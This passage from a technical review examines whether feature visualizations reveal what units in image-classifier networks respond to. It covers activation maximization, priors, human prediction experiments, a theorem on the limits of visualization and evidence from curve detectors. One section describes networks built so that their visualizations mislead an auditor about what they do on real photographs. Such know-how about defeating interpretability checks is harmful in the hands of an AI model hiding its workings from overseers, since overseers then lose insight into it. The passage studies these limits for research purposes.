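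Rasmussen and colleagues then averaged the 20 faces of each sex that the model scored as most left-wing and the 20 that it scored as most right-wing. The right-wing averages looked happier, and the average right-wing woman perhaps looked more attractive, but the male averages showed no obvious difference in masculinity. The researchers also measured these properties in the individual photographs. The model's right-wing score correlated with a happy expression at 0.17 in men and 0.15 in women. Its correlation with attractiveness was 0.11 in women and practically zero in men, and it had no detectable connection with masculinity in men.

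The measurements confirmed the differences suggested by the averages, but also showed that they were small. A correlation of 0.17 means that happiness accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the model's score. Happiness looks more important in the composites because they show only the most extreme faces. If both happiness and the score were normally distributed, people with scores 2.5 standard deviations above the mean would differ in happiness from those 2.5 below it by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The difference between the right-wing and left-wing halves of the photographs would be only about 0.27 standard deviations.

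Even these correlations don't prove that the model responds to smiles, because something else that goes along with smiling could raise its score. Proving it would take an intervention, such as comparing the model's scores for photographs of the same person with and without a smile.

The argument over camera angles has continued. Kosinski and colleagues (2024) predicted political orientation from expressionless faces, with a correlation of 0.22 between predicted and actual orientation, and again published composites. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) interpret the difference between these composites as a tilt of the head. They accept that models like these find real patterns in photographs, but object that researchers choose one cause without ruling out the others. The two explanations could be tested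 on photographs in which the heads are at the same angle, where a difference due only to tilt should disappear and a difference in face shape should remain.

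## What does a feature visualization show?

A composite of a model's highest-scoring faces includes anything that tends to accompany a high score, because it is made from real photographs. Activation maximization needs no photographs and changes an image only in ways that raise a unit's activation, so the result depends on the network's weights. But the result is an extreme case, and it is usually unrecognizable unless researchers restrict which images the search can produce.

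### The procedure

If A(x) is a unit's activation for an image x, activation maximization looks for the image that makes

A(x) − λR(x)

as large as possible. R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, such as the total difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. A typical version works as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Make a copy with a small random shift, rotation and change of size, and feed it to the network.
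3. Compute the gradient, which lists how much A(x) − λR(x) would change if each pixel of the original became slightly brighter.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 hundreds or thousands of times.

The random changes in step 2 suppress the fine noise that otherwise dominates the picture. *Feature Visualization* traces part of this noise to layers that skip or merge positions, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Suppose a checkerboard of single light and dark pixels raises the activation by 1. Shifting it by one pixel swaps the light and dark pixels, so it then lowers the activation by 1, and over many random shifts these effects cancel. A broad curve survives because it hardly changes when it moves by one pixel. In each of 2,560 steps, *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated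 it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), using networks trained on handwritten digits and on photograph patches of 12 by 12 pixels. They rescaled the image after every step instead of using a penalty, so that its length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matched the average for training examples. They tried nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same picture. This was no longer true with patches of 20 by 20 pixels.

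Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to the class scores of a network trained on ImageNet, with the squared length of the image as the penalty. They maximized the score rather than the softmax probability because the probability can rise when other scores fall. In the earlier example, with scores of 4 for cow, 2 for horse and 1 for camel, lowering the horse and camel scores by 3 points each raises the probability of "cow" from 84 to 99 percent without making the image more like a cow. Simonyan and colleagues remarked that their pictures captured different aspects of a class in a single image.

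*Feature Visualization* added the random transformations described above and a search that adjusts the waves making up an image instead of its pixels. Adjusting the waves can change which peak of the activation the search reaches, though the peaks themselves stay the same. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used much the same method on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image to each other. For the class "ladybug", the images from all four networks had red and black spots, but those from the smallest network tended to repeat the whole insect and those from the transformer were more diffuse.

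### A filter instead of an average

For a unit that computes a weighted sum w·x, the image x of a given length that maximizes the sum points in the same direction as w. The sum equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine is largest when the angle is zero. Penalizing the squared length instead of fixing the length gives the same direction, since w·x − λ‖x‖² is largest at x = w/(2λ). The picture is therefore the unit's filter, as Erhan and colleagues noted, and not the class average.

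In the example of the animal's coat and the grey rock, the best classifier has the filter (1, −1), while the class average is (1, 0). Activation maximization would produce a light coat next to a dark rock, which would show that the classifier uses the rock. The class average does not show this. However, the image would also be exaggerated. Inputs in that example typically have a length of about 3, and an image of that length in the filter's direction is (2.1, −2.1), which scores 4.2, while every real photograph of that species scores exactly 1.

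A cue's strength in the picture may not match its weight either. A unit might give one pixel a weight of 1 and another 0.2. If the length of the image vector is limited, the best image makes the first pixel five times as strong as the second. But if each pixel only has to stay between black and white, the best image sets both to full brightness, and the minor cue looks as important as the major one.

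### Two units with the same two cues

Most units are not weighted sums of the pixels, so one picture can leave out half of what activates them. Let a and b be perpendicular image patterns of length 1 (a·b = 0). Pattern a might be rows of fruit and pattern b a shop front. Given an input image x, one unit outputs the larger of a·x and b·x, and another outputs their sum.

| Image of length 1 | Unit that takes the larger response | Unit that adds the responses |
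|---|---|---|
| a alone | 1 | 1 |
| b alone | 1 | 1 |
| The blend (a + b)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The first unit has two best images, fruit (a) and a shop front (b). A search that starts slightly closer to a will end at a, and a viewer who sees only that image will conclude that the unit detects fruit. The unit's second facet, the shop front, does not appear in the image. Trying more random starts helps if enough of them lead to each facet. If only 5 percent of starts lead to b, nine starts will all miss it 63 percent of the time.

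The adding unit responds most strongly to one image, a blend of the two patterns, and optimization reaches it from any starting image. The picture shows both cues, but it may be an overlay of fruit and shop front that no camera would record. If real photographs contain only one of the two patterns at a time, the two units respond identically to all of them, even though their feature visualizations look very different.

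We can't use an average to distinguish these units. If half the images in a class are a and half are b, the average is (a + b)/2, a fainter version of the blend. It excites the first unit only half as much as any real member of the class does.

### Dumbbells with arms

The best-known discovery made with a feature visualization comes from *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which shows pictures of various objects generated with the help of a classifier at Google. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers concluded that the network had failed to separate the object from the person lifting it, and suggested that its training images had perhaps never included a dumbbell without an arm.

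The pictures are good evidence about the training photographs. The constraint Mordvintsev and colleagues describe required only that the image have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. Such a constraint can smooth a picture but is unlikely to produce an arm. The arms therefore probably came from the weights, which were learned from photographs in which people often held dumbbells. The pictures cannot show that people always held them, because an arm will raise the score even if it is just common in photographs of dumbbells and rarer elsewhere.

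*Inceptionism* reports no test of how the arm affects recognition in ordinary photographs. Activation maximization adds anything that raises the score, so the pictures cannot show whether the network needs an arm to recognize a dumbbell or the arm only helps a little, as grass might help it recognize a cow. The researchers could have tested this by showing the network dumbbells without arms, the same photographs with arms added, and arms without dumbbells.

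### Several pictures for one unit

One remedy for missing facets is to optimize several images at once while penalizing similarity between them. *Feature Visualization* measures this similarity by comparing which channels of the network tend to be active together in each image. For one unit, the ordinary method produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon with fur-like texture and colour. Diverse images for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars.

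The penalty can also create meaningless differences. For the adding unit, the blend is the only best image, so two images can become less alike only by moving away from it. The optimization can add an unrelated pattern to one image and subtract it from the other. *Feature Visualization* found that the pressure to differ can make unrelated things such as eyes appear. The optimization can also move one image towards a and the other towards b, which makes the adding unit look like the unit with two facets. Feeding the network a blend of the two images would tell these units apart, since the blend lowers the two-facet unit's activation to 0.71 and raises the adding unit's to 1.41.

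Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used averages as starting points. They computed a vector of 4,096 activations from a late layer of the network for each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in a class. They then compressed the vectors to two dimensions, keeping similar photographs close together, and divided them into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started activation maximization from this blurred image instead of from noise.

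For the class "grocery store", the resulting pictures included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. For "bell pepper", separate pictures showed red, yellow and green peppers. Some pictures made to activate the grocery store unit scored even higher for a kind of fruit than for "grocery store", so a picture can raise a unit's activation without being a typical example of its class.

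Nguyen and colleagues also started the search from a blend of two photographs from different clusters. It usually ended at one facet or the other instead of a mixture, as it would if the unit took the larger of its responses to the two facets. But starting from a stuffed or cut-open pepper produced a whole one, and starting from a fish raised the activation of the "fishing reel" unit by producing more fish rather than a reel. Fish may therefore be part of what the unit detects, like the arms in the dumbbell visualizations, though this too would need a test on real photographs.

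Nguyen and colleagues set the number of facets by hand, so the clustering returns ten groups whether a class has two kinds of photograph or fifty. They were unsure how to interpret some units in the middle of the network. The picture for one unit seemed to combine a turtle and a scuba diver, and the photographs that activated it most showed turtles, divers, whales and sharks. The unit may respond to underwater scenes in general, or the cluster may have mixed several facets together. Two other explanation methods did not settle the question. *Feature Visualization* describes the approach as having limited success.

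### What a prior adds

Every penalty in activation maximization works as a prior, an assumption about which images are likely. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that maximizing A(x) − λR(x), the activation minus the penalty, is the same as finding the most probable image when probability is proportional to e^(A(x) − λR(x)). The factor e^(−λR(x)) is the prior. For example, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels gives smooth images a higher prior probability, so some of the smoothness in the picture comes from the penalty.

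A more realistic prior supplies more of the content. Suppose that the prior is a bell curve with the same covariance matrix Σ as real photographs, and that the unit is a weighted sum. The search then maximizes

w·x − ½λ xᵀΣ⁻¹x,

where the second term penalizes combinations of pixel values that are rare in photographs. The best image is x = Σw/λ. Apart from its overall strength, this is the pattern rather than the filter, so the prior has turned the feature visualization back into the kind of picture that an average gives.

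For the coat and the rock, Σw is (1, 0), so the rock disappears from the picture even though the unit uses it. The picture can also show something the unit doesn't use, such as the animal's reflection in the pond. A unit that uses only the coat has the filter (1, 0) for coat and reflection, but the reflection varies with the coat, so Σw is (5, 5) and the picture shows both equally. In both cases, the picture looks more natural but is a worse guide to what the unit uses.

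Image generators are much stronger priors than a bell curve. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead of pixels. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, and a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, draws what the sentence describes. The classifier's response to the image guides the choice of words. If the diffusion model usually draws a gym around a dumbbell, the picture will contain a gym whether or not the classifier responds to gyms.

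Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 people to compare the pictures with heat maps of the regions that a classifier attended to. Participants more often saw a similarity in meaning or context for DEXTER's pictures, and in shape, texture or colour for those from an earlier diffusion method, DiffExplainer. They chose "none" less often for DEXTER. The comparison measures how well people think the pictures match the highlighted regions, but it doesn't separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's.

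Feature visualization can also produce recognizable results without a prior on images. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) change the direction of each step by replacing the abrupt on-off switching of units with a gradual version when working backwards through the network. Ten steps towards "ostrich" added necks, eyes and beaks to photographs without ostriches. This method still relies on an assumption, but about the gradient rather than the image, since the steps no longer follow the exact slope of the network's score.

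### Matching the distribution of natural images

Some recent methods no longer maximize activation. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) look for an image whose activations are distributed like those of real photographs. To visualize a class, they take a random selection of its photographs and record how strongly each channel in several layers responds at every position. They sort each channel's responses by size, average the sorted lists over the photographs, and adjust a synthetic image until its sorted responses match the averaged list for each channel.

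Suppose a channel responds to eyes, and its responses at four positions are 0, 0, 1 and 5 in one photograph and 0, 0, 2 and 3 in another. The target is then 0, 0, 1.5 and 4. An image covered in eyes, with a response of 5 everywhere, would fit this target badly, but ordinary activation maximization might well produce such an image.

Görgün and colleagues gave the finished pictures to both CLIP and the network under study, ResNet50, and counted how often each recognized the intended class. MACO is a form of activation maximization that fixes the strengths of the waves in the image at those of a typical photograph and optimizes only their phases. DeepInversion optimizes the image for both a high class score and matching statistics.

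| Method | Recognized by ResNet50 | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* | 21.30% | 6.73% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 29.90% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% |

CLIP recognized 69.11 percent of real photographs and almost as high a share of VITAL's pictures. Participants in a 58-person study also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately without seeing the class name.

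These results show that the pictures are recognizable, but not that they show what the class unit uses. In the basic version for classes, the target comes from the photographs and the network's earlier layers, not from the class unit's weights. Two classifiers with the same earlier layers would therefore get the same picture of a cow even if one relied on the head and the other on the grass. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues try to exclude irrelevant features, such as grass that merely appears alongside a beak, by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so how well the method works depends on the estimate.

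Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, draws many images at random instead of building one. It aims to produce each image x with a probability proportional to p(x)e^(βs(x)), where p(x) is the image's probability under a diffusion model, s(x) is the unit's activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. Suppose 1 percent of natural images give an activation of 5 and the rest give 0. Then 1 percent of the samples excite the unit when β = 0, 60 percent when β = 1, and over 99 percent when β = 2. The samples can show several facets, roughly in proportion to how common they are among images with the same activation.

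They tested the method on DINOv3, a recent vision model, using 100 features from a sparse autoencoder-like network, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations, about 15 to 17 on average. Four people and two language models then rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. EnergyDPS also did better on automatic measures of image quality, though its lead over DiffExplainer was negligible on one of them.

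In another experiment, they added a second goal, matching a fixed text as measured by CLIP, and gradually strengthened it. The feature's activation stayed high, between 16.1 and 17.7, while the content of the images changed markedly. A viewer who saw only one of these images could easily attribute to the feature content that came from the text.

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) needed a realistic starting image to visualize features inside a diffusion model, because without one every channel they tried gave only noise. They made the starting image by amplifying the chosen feature while the diffusion model generated a picture. Visualizing one feature this way produced coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The dataset images that activated this feature shared the diagonal arrangement but no common object, so the pattern would have been hard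 to identify from them alone. The synthetic images reached an activation of 10.6, compared with at most 3 to 4 in normal operation. They judged the results by eye, because researchers have no accepted measure of how interpretable a picture is.

A recognizable picture does not necessarily help a viewer predict a unit's activation on a new photograph. A prior that favours natural images should help, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss unnatural inputs that matter to the model. If natural images contain either fruit or a shop front but never both, their method would give the same samples for the unit that takes the larger of its responses to the two and the unit that adds them. The samples would correctly show how both units respond to ordinary photographs, but not that a collage of fruit and a shop front activates the adding unit twice as much as the other.

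## Do feature visualizations explain how a network handles ordinary images?

A network normally processes photographs, so a feature visualization should help a viewer predict how a unit responds to photographs. Several experiments have measured how well people make these predictions. Other work has looked inside the networks to find out whether a unit can respond differently to synthetic images than to real ones.

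### Choosing the photograph that excites a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) was the first study to test how well people can predict the activations of units in the middle of a network. Participants saw two photographs, one that excites a unit of GoogLeNet very strongly and one that excites it very little, and had to pick the one that excites it strongly. Beside the two photographs were reference images that excite the unit most and least, which were either real photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

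In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic references. Guessing would give 50 percent, and people who saw no references did little better, so the visualizations do contain information about real photographs. But with real photographs as references, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, people chose correctly 92 percent of the time. They were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

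A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between people who were familiar with this kind of network and people who weren't. In the first experiment, it made little difference whether the researchers had picked units at random or for their clear visualizations. This result counts against critics' suspicion that published visualizations work only for a few well-chosen units, although the comparison was small.

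The task was easy in one respect, because the two photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activations. It also favoured real reference images, because they came from the same collection as the photographs in the question. Suppose a unit responds to cows' heads and its top-activating examples all show cows on grass. A viewer who wrongly concludes that the unit responds to grass will still choose the photograph of a cow on grass. A synthetic image showing only the head would give the viewer a better idea of what activates the unit, but it would not raise the viewer's score.

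### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimization isolates what causes a unit to activate. If so, people who have seen a unit's visualization should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the unit's activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test this.

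The researchers made two copies of photographs that strongly excite a unit and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each copy with the square's average colour. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excites the unit more. Four groups of 50 people each saw a different kind of reference image: synthetic images, real photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. A fifth group of 50 saw no reference images.

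| References | Choosing between two photographs (2020) | Choosing between two covered copies (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 82% | 68% |
| Real top-activating examples | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

Participants also scored 66 to 67 percent with the mixed and blurred references. They did significantly better with any kind of reference than with none, but their scores did not differ significantly between kinds. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so a lack of effort does not explain the low scores.

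People can guess many of the answers without knowing anything about the unit, since covering the main object in a photograph often lowers the activation. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is visible gave the right answer about 63 percent of the time. People who saw the visualizations did only about five percentage points better than this rule, which needs no references.

Visualizations could still contain information about causes despite the experiment's results. A square of fixed size may cover only part of what excites a unit, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Scores also varied by unit, with a few high and one clearly below chance. But if synthetic images isolate causes better than photographs do, the participants couldn't use that advantage.

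Newer visualizations may do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used the same kind of task to test MACO, the method that optimizes only the phases of an image's waves. Among 174 participants, the visualization condition and the choice of network both significantly affected the odds of a correct answer. But the units came from the output layer, where each stands for a whole class. Viewers who recognize the class in the picture can use what they already know about the object, which is harder to do for a unit in the middle of a network.

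### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether units in better networks are easier to understand. They repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images.

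With real photographs as references, people scored about 80 percent for all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were somewhat harder. Real photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network, including one trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. That training did make the synthetic images more useful.

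For two of the networks, the researchers also made the task slightly harder by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the most extreme ones. Scores with real references dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic references fell close to chance. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do. So people who could use a visualization to recognize the photographs that activated a unit most did little better than guessing on photographs that ranked only slightly lower.

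One possible explanation is that a unit responds to something different at lower activations, which the references could not have shown. The researchers consider this unlikely because the activations have a smooth distribution with a single peak. But two groups can combine into a single peak, as the heights of men and women do, so this doesn't rule it out. If the response does change, a viewer who sees only the extremes would not know.

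Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the choice task. They replaced the top-activating references with photographs that ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 and so revealed little about the unit. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for the network ViT-B/32. They could still rule out a photograph if it resembled the references that excite the unit least. In the 2023 study, people had scored 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. Relative to these new baselines, ViT-B/32 did better than ResNet-50, so small differences between networks in the 2023 study mean little.

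This shortcut does not explain why real photographs help more than synthetic ones. Borowski and colleagues also tested people with a single top-activating image and no low-activation images, so people could not rule out an answer by its resemblance to a low-activation image. They scored 65 percent with a synthetic image and 73 percent with a real one.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks, in which participants clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. The study covered six vision transformers and analysed the answers of 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score for clicking was 86 for a network trained on labelled photographs and between 71 and about 80 for four foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks. A network's performance on other tasks did not predict how understandable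 its features were. People felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, although they were worst at locating them. Everyone saw a MACO visualization, nine real photographs and heat maps together, so the study doesn't show how much the visualizations contributed.

### Networks built to give a false picture

The experiments on people don't show whether viewers misread the pictures or the pictures contain too little information. Geirhos and colleagues avoided relying on viewers by building networks in which a unit's visualization is unrelated to the unit's response to photographs.

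Their first construction starts with two existing units, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts. They added a detector, E, and trained it to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during activation maximization. This is an easy distinction, because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. Three more units combine the outputs:

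B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a number larger than any activation of D or F. Suppose that k is 100, D is 3 and F is 7. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is max(0, 3 − 100) = 0 and C is max(0, 7 + 100 − 100) = 7. Unit A outputs 7, as the feather unit does. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so B is 3 and C is max(0, 7 − 100) = 0. Unit A outputs 3, as the donut unit does. Someone who visualizes A will see a donut, although in photographs A responds to feathers and not to donuts.

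Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet, so that each unit's visualization was that of a different class. In another version, a unit's visualization showed the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent, because the detector was wrong on about one in 200 images.

Their other construction needs no detector. Synthetic images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does, so they added a term to the unit's output that stays at zero over the range of activations that photographs cause. Above that range, the term grows and determines where the search goes. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 units then had almost the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change. The method also worked when the search started from a photograph instead of noise.

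Building these constructions requires access to the network and an intention to deceive, and most developers have no such intention. A careful auditor might also discover them. In the first construction, units D and F keep their original visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues accept that someone who knew about a particular trick could easily build a detector for it, but they are more concerned about a regulator who receives a network from a company and doesn't know which trick to look for.

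The constructions also matter for networks that nobody has manipulated, because they show a gap in the argument that optimization reveals what causes a unit to activate. The donut in the synthetic image causes unit A to activate, since removing it would lower the activation. But it has this effect only in images that the detector classifies as synthetic. To conclude that donuts also activate the unit in photographs, we have to assume that the unit works the same way on both kinds of image.

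### Comparing activations in an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues tested this assumption in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They reasoned that if a visualization of the class "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They used classes because it is clear what a unit in the last layer should respond to.

For each layer, they measured the similarity of two images by the rank correlation of their activations, which is high if the same units are among the most active for both. They then put the similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class on a scale:

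score = (s_vis − s_other) / (s_same − s_other),

where s_vis is that similarity, s_same is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class, and s_other is the average between photographs of different classes. If s_same is 0.30, s_other is 0.10 and s_vis is 0.12, for example, the score is 0.1. A score of 1 means that the visualization of a cat is as similar to a photograph of a cat as another photograph of a cat would be. A score of 0 means that it is no more similar than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza.

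The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. To test whether the unusual look of synthetic images explained this, the researchers repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs. One of them, NINCO, contains only photographs of things outside the network's classes. Even in NINCO, photographs of the same kind of thing were more similar to each other through most of the network than the visualizations were to ordinary photographs of their class.

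From this, Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence is strongest for the middle layers, which *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects. In these layers, a useful picture of a cat ought to have something in common with a photograph of one, but the scores were near zero. Near-zero scores in the early layers are weaker evidence, because a synthetic cat could reasonably have strange colours and textures, which would change the responses there, and still show the right object.

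The measurement compares activations position by position, so a synthetic image with several cat faces in odd places may score poorly even if the faces activate the right channels. Photographs of cats also differ in layout, but probably less. The comparison covered only ten classes, one network and one visualization method, and more realistic methods might score higher.

The researchers point out that a high score would not prove that a visualization is accurate. Suppose a unit responds only to grass, but its visualization shows a realistic cow standing on grass. The network would process the picture much like a photograph of a cow in a pasture, so the picture would get a high score even though it would mislead viewers into thinking the unit responds to cows.

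### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about when a visualization is guaranteed to support predictions. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image (a list of numbers between 0 and 1) into an activation between 0 and 1. They assume the visualization works perfectly, so the viewer learns which image gives the highest activation, which gives the lowest, and what the two activations are. The viewer may use any method to make predictions about other images from this information.

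A viewer who always predicts the activation halfway between the lowest and the highest is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that, for a wide variety of functions, no method can guarantee a smaller error. Whatever method the viewer uses, and whatever visualization they see, some unit has exactly that visualization but, for some image, an activation at least half the range away from the viewer's prediction.

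To see why, suppose an image has a single pixel whose brightness x ranges from 0 to 1. One unit outputs x and another outputs x¹⁰⁰. Both units output their minimum, 0, at x = 0 and their maximum, 1, at x = 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at x = 0.9, the first outputs 0.9 and the second about 0.00003. Someone who sees only the visualizations has to predict the same activation for both units, so at least one prediction will be off by about 0.45 or more. They can't even tell whether a unit's activation is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

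The proof uses functions made of straight pieces, which a small neural network can compute exactly. The unit max(0, 2x − 1) stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1. The unit 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x) climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays there, so at x = 0.5 the two differ by the entire range. Each has a flat stretch where many values of x tie for the minimum or maximum, but tilting these stretches slightly would remove the ties and hardly change the gap.

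Extra knowledge about the unit helps less than one might expect:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can the viewer always predict its activation approximately? | Can the viewer always tell if it is closer to the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimize its average error | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
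| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downward) | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the theorem is slightly weaker and guarantees an error of at least a quarter of the range instead of half.

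The row for a weighted sum of several inputs is consistent with the fact that activation maximization can recover such a unit's filter. Recovering the filter requires a limit on the length of the image vector. The theorem limits only the individual pixels, so the best image doesn't show the sizes of the weights.

For example, one unit might output 0.99x₁ + 0.01(1 − x₂) and another 0.01x₁ + 0.99(1 − x₂). Both are highest when the first pixel is white and the second black, and lowest when the colours are reversed. But if both pixels are white, the first unit outputs 0.99 and the second 0.01. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the image could make the prediction reliable in this case.

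The theorem rules out a guarantee that visualizations will work, but they can still succeed for a particular unit. People's 82 percent score in the first experiment is therefore compatible with the theorem, especially since the two photographs came from the extremes. The way people read visualizations may suit many of the units that training produces. However, it would fail for other possible units with the same visualizations, and a viewer can't tell from the picture alone which kind of unit it shows.

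The proof also concerns the worst image for each prediction, which might not be an image any camera would take. Nobody knows how often trained networks contain units as misleading as those in the proof. Geirhos and colleagues observe that these functions are simple enough for a network to learn, but they leave open how likely that is, which may depend on the training data.

The theorem suggests that units closer to a simple weighted sum should be easier to understand. The researchers tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet, using the human scores from the 2023 study. They started activation maximization from real photographs and measured how sharply the search changed direction between steps. For a weighted sum, the direction would not change at all. Units with sharper turns at the start of the search tended to have lower human scores, with a correlation of −0.36. But another measure of how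 straight the path was had practically no correlation with the scores (0.02), and the researchers describe the evidence as very preliminary.

### Evidence from the curve detectors

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm what a unit does, and always combining them with other methods. Some researchers who rely on visualizations also combine them with other evidence. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that certain units in GoogLeNet detect curves, and only one is based on feature visualization.

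Activation maximization reliably produces curves for these units. The real photographs that excite the units most also contain curves at the expected angle, while those that excite them moderately contain less perfect curves. Drawings of curves excite the units much more than straight lines and sharp corners do. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph that excites one unit, that unit's activation fell and the activation of the unit for the next angle rose.

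The other three arguments come from the network's weights. The weights leading into the units form a recognizable procedure for detecting curves, and units in later layers use the results to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes. Finally, the researchers followed their explanation to set the weights of an artificial copy of the units by hand, and the copy behaved much like the original.

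In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) describe the tests in detail and raise the main objection to visualizations. They ask whether the images that excite a unit most are representative of its behaviour, since it might respond to something quite different at lower activations. They write that there is "no substitute" for looking at how the unit responds to images from the dataset.

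Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand, chosen from the whole range of one unit's activations, without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, and these groups corresponded well to different levels of activation. The researchers also drew curves with various angles and radii, some of which excited units up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation for the dataset. Such drawings can separate a curve from things that usually accompany it. For example, many of the photographs that excite the unit most show clocks, so a viewer who saw only those might conclude that it detects clocks.

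The results were less clear at low activations. The unit was active for only about 11 percent of image patches, usually weakly. Most patches that would count as curves excited it barely or not at all. The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They therefore also weighted each image by its activation, and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the unit's total output. They suspect that much of the rest came from subtle curves the labelling missed.

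Together, these results are strong evidence that the units detect curves in ordinary photographs. The visualizations suggested the correct hypothesis in this case, but most of the support for it comes from tests that could have shown it was wrong. Those tests are easier to run for curves than for most features, because it is easy to draw a curve with a chosen angle and radius. Even so, the researchers spent months on these units, when they had expected to spend a week.

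For more complicated units, Olah and colleagues often accept less evidence. For a unit that seems to detect dogs' heads in any position, they consider a visualization and real examples together to be "already quite a strong argument". In their view, the visualization establishes a cause of the unit's activation, and the examples show whether the unit also responds to something else. It is still common to use the two methods in this way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses dataset examples to see how a feature behaves on real data and feature visualization to help isolate what activates it.

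Using both kinds of picture together can correct a false impression from either one. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, a range that someone who saw only one picture would miss. But if both kinds of picture show only the highest activations, they share the weakness found in the 99th-percentile experiment. Cammarata and colleagues avoided this by also examining moderate and weak activations.

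### Manipulating the real examples

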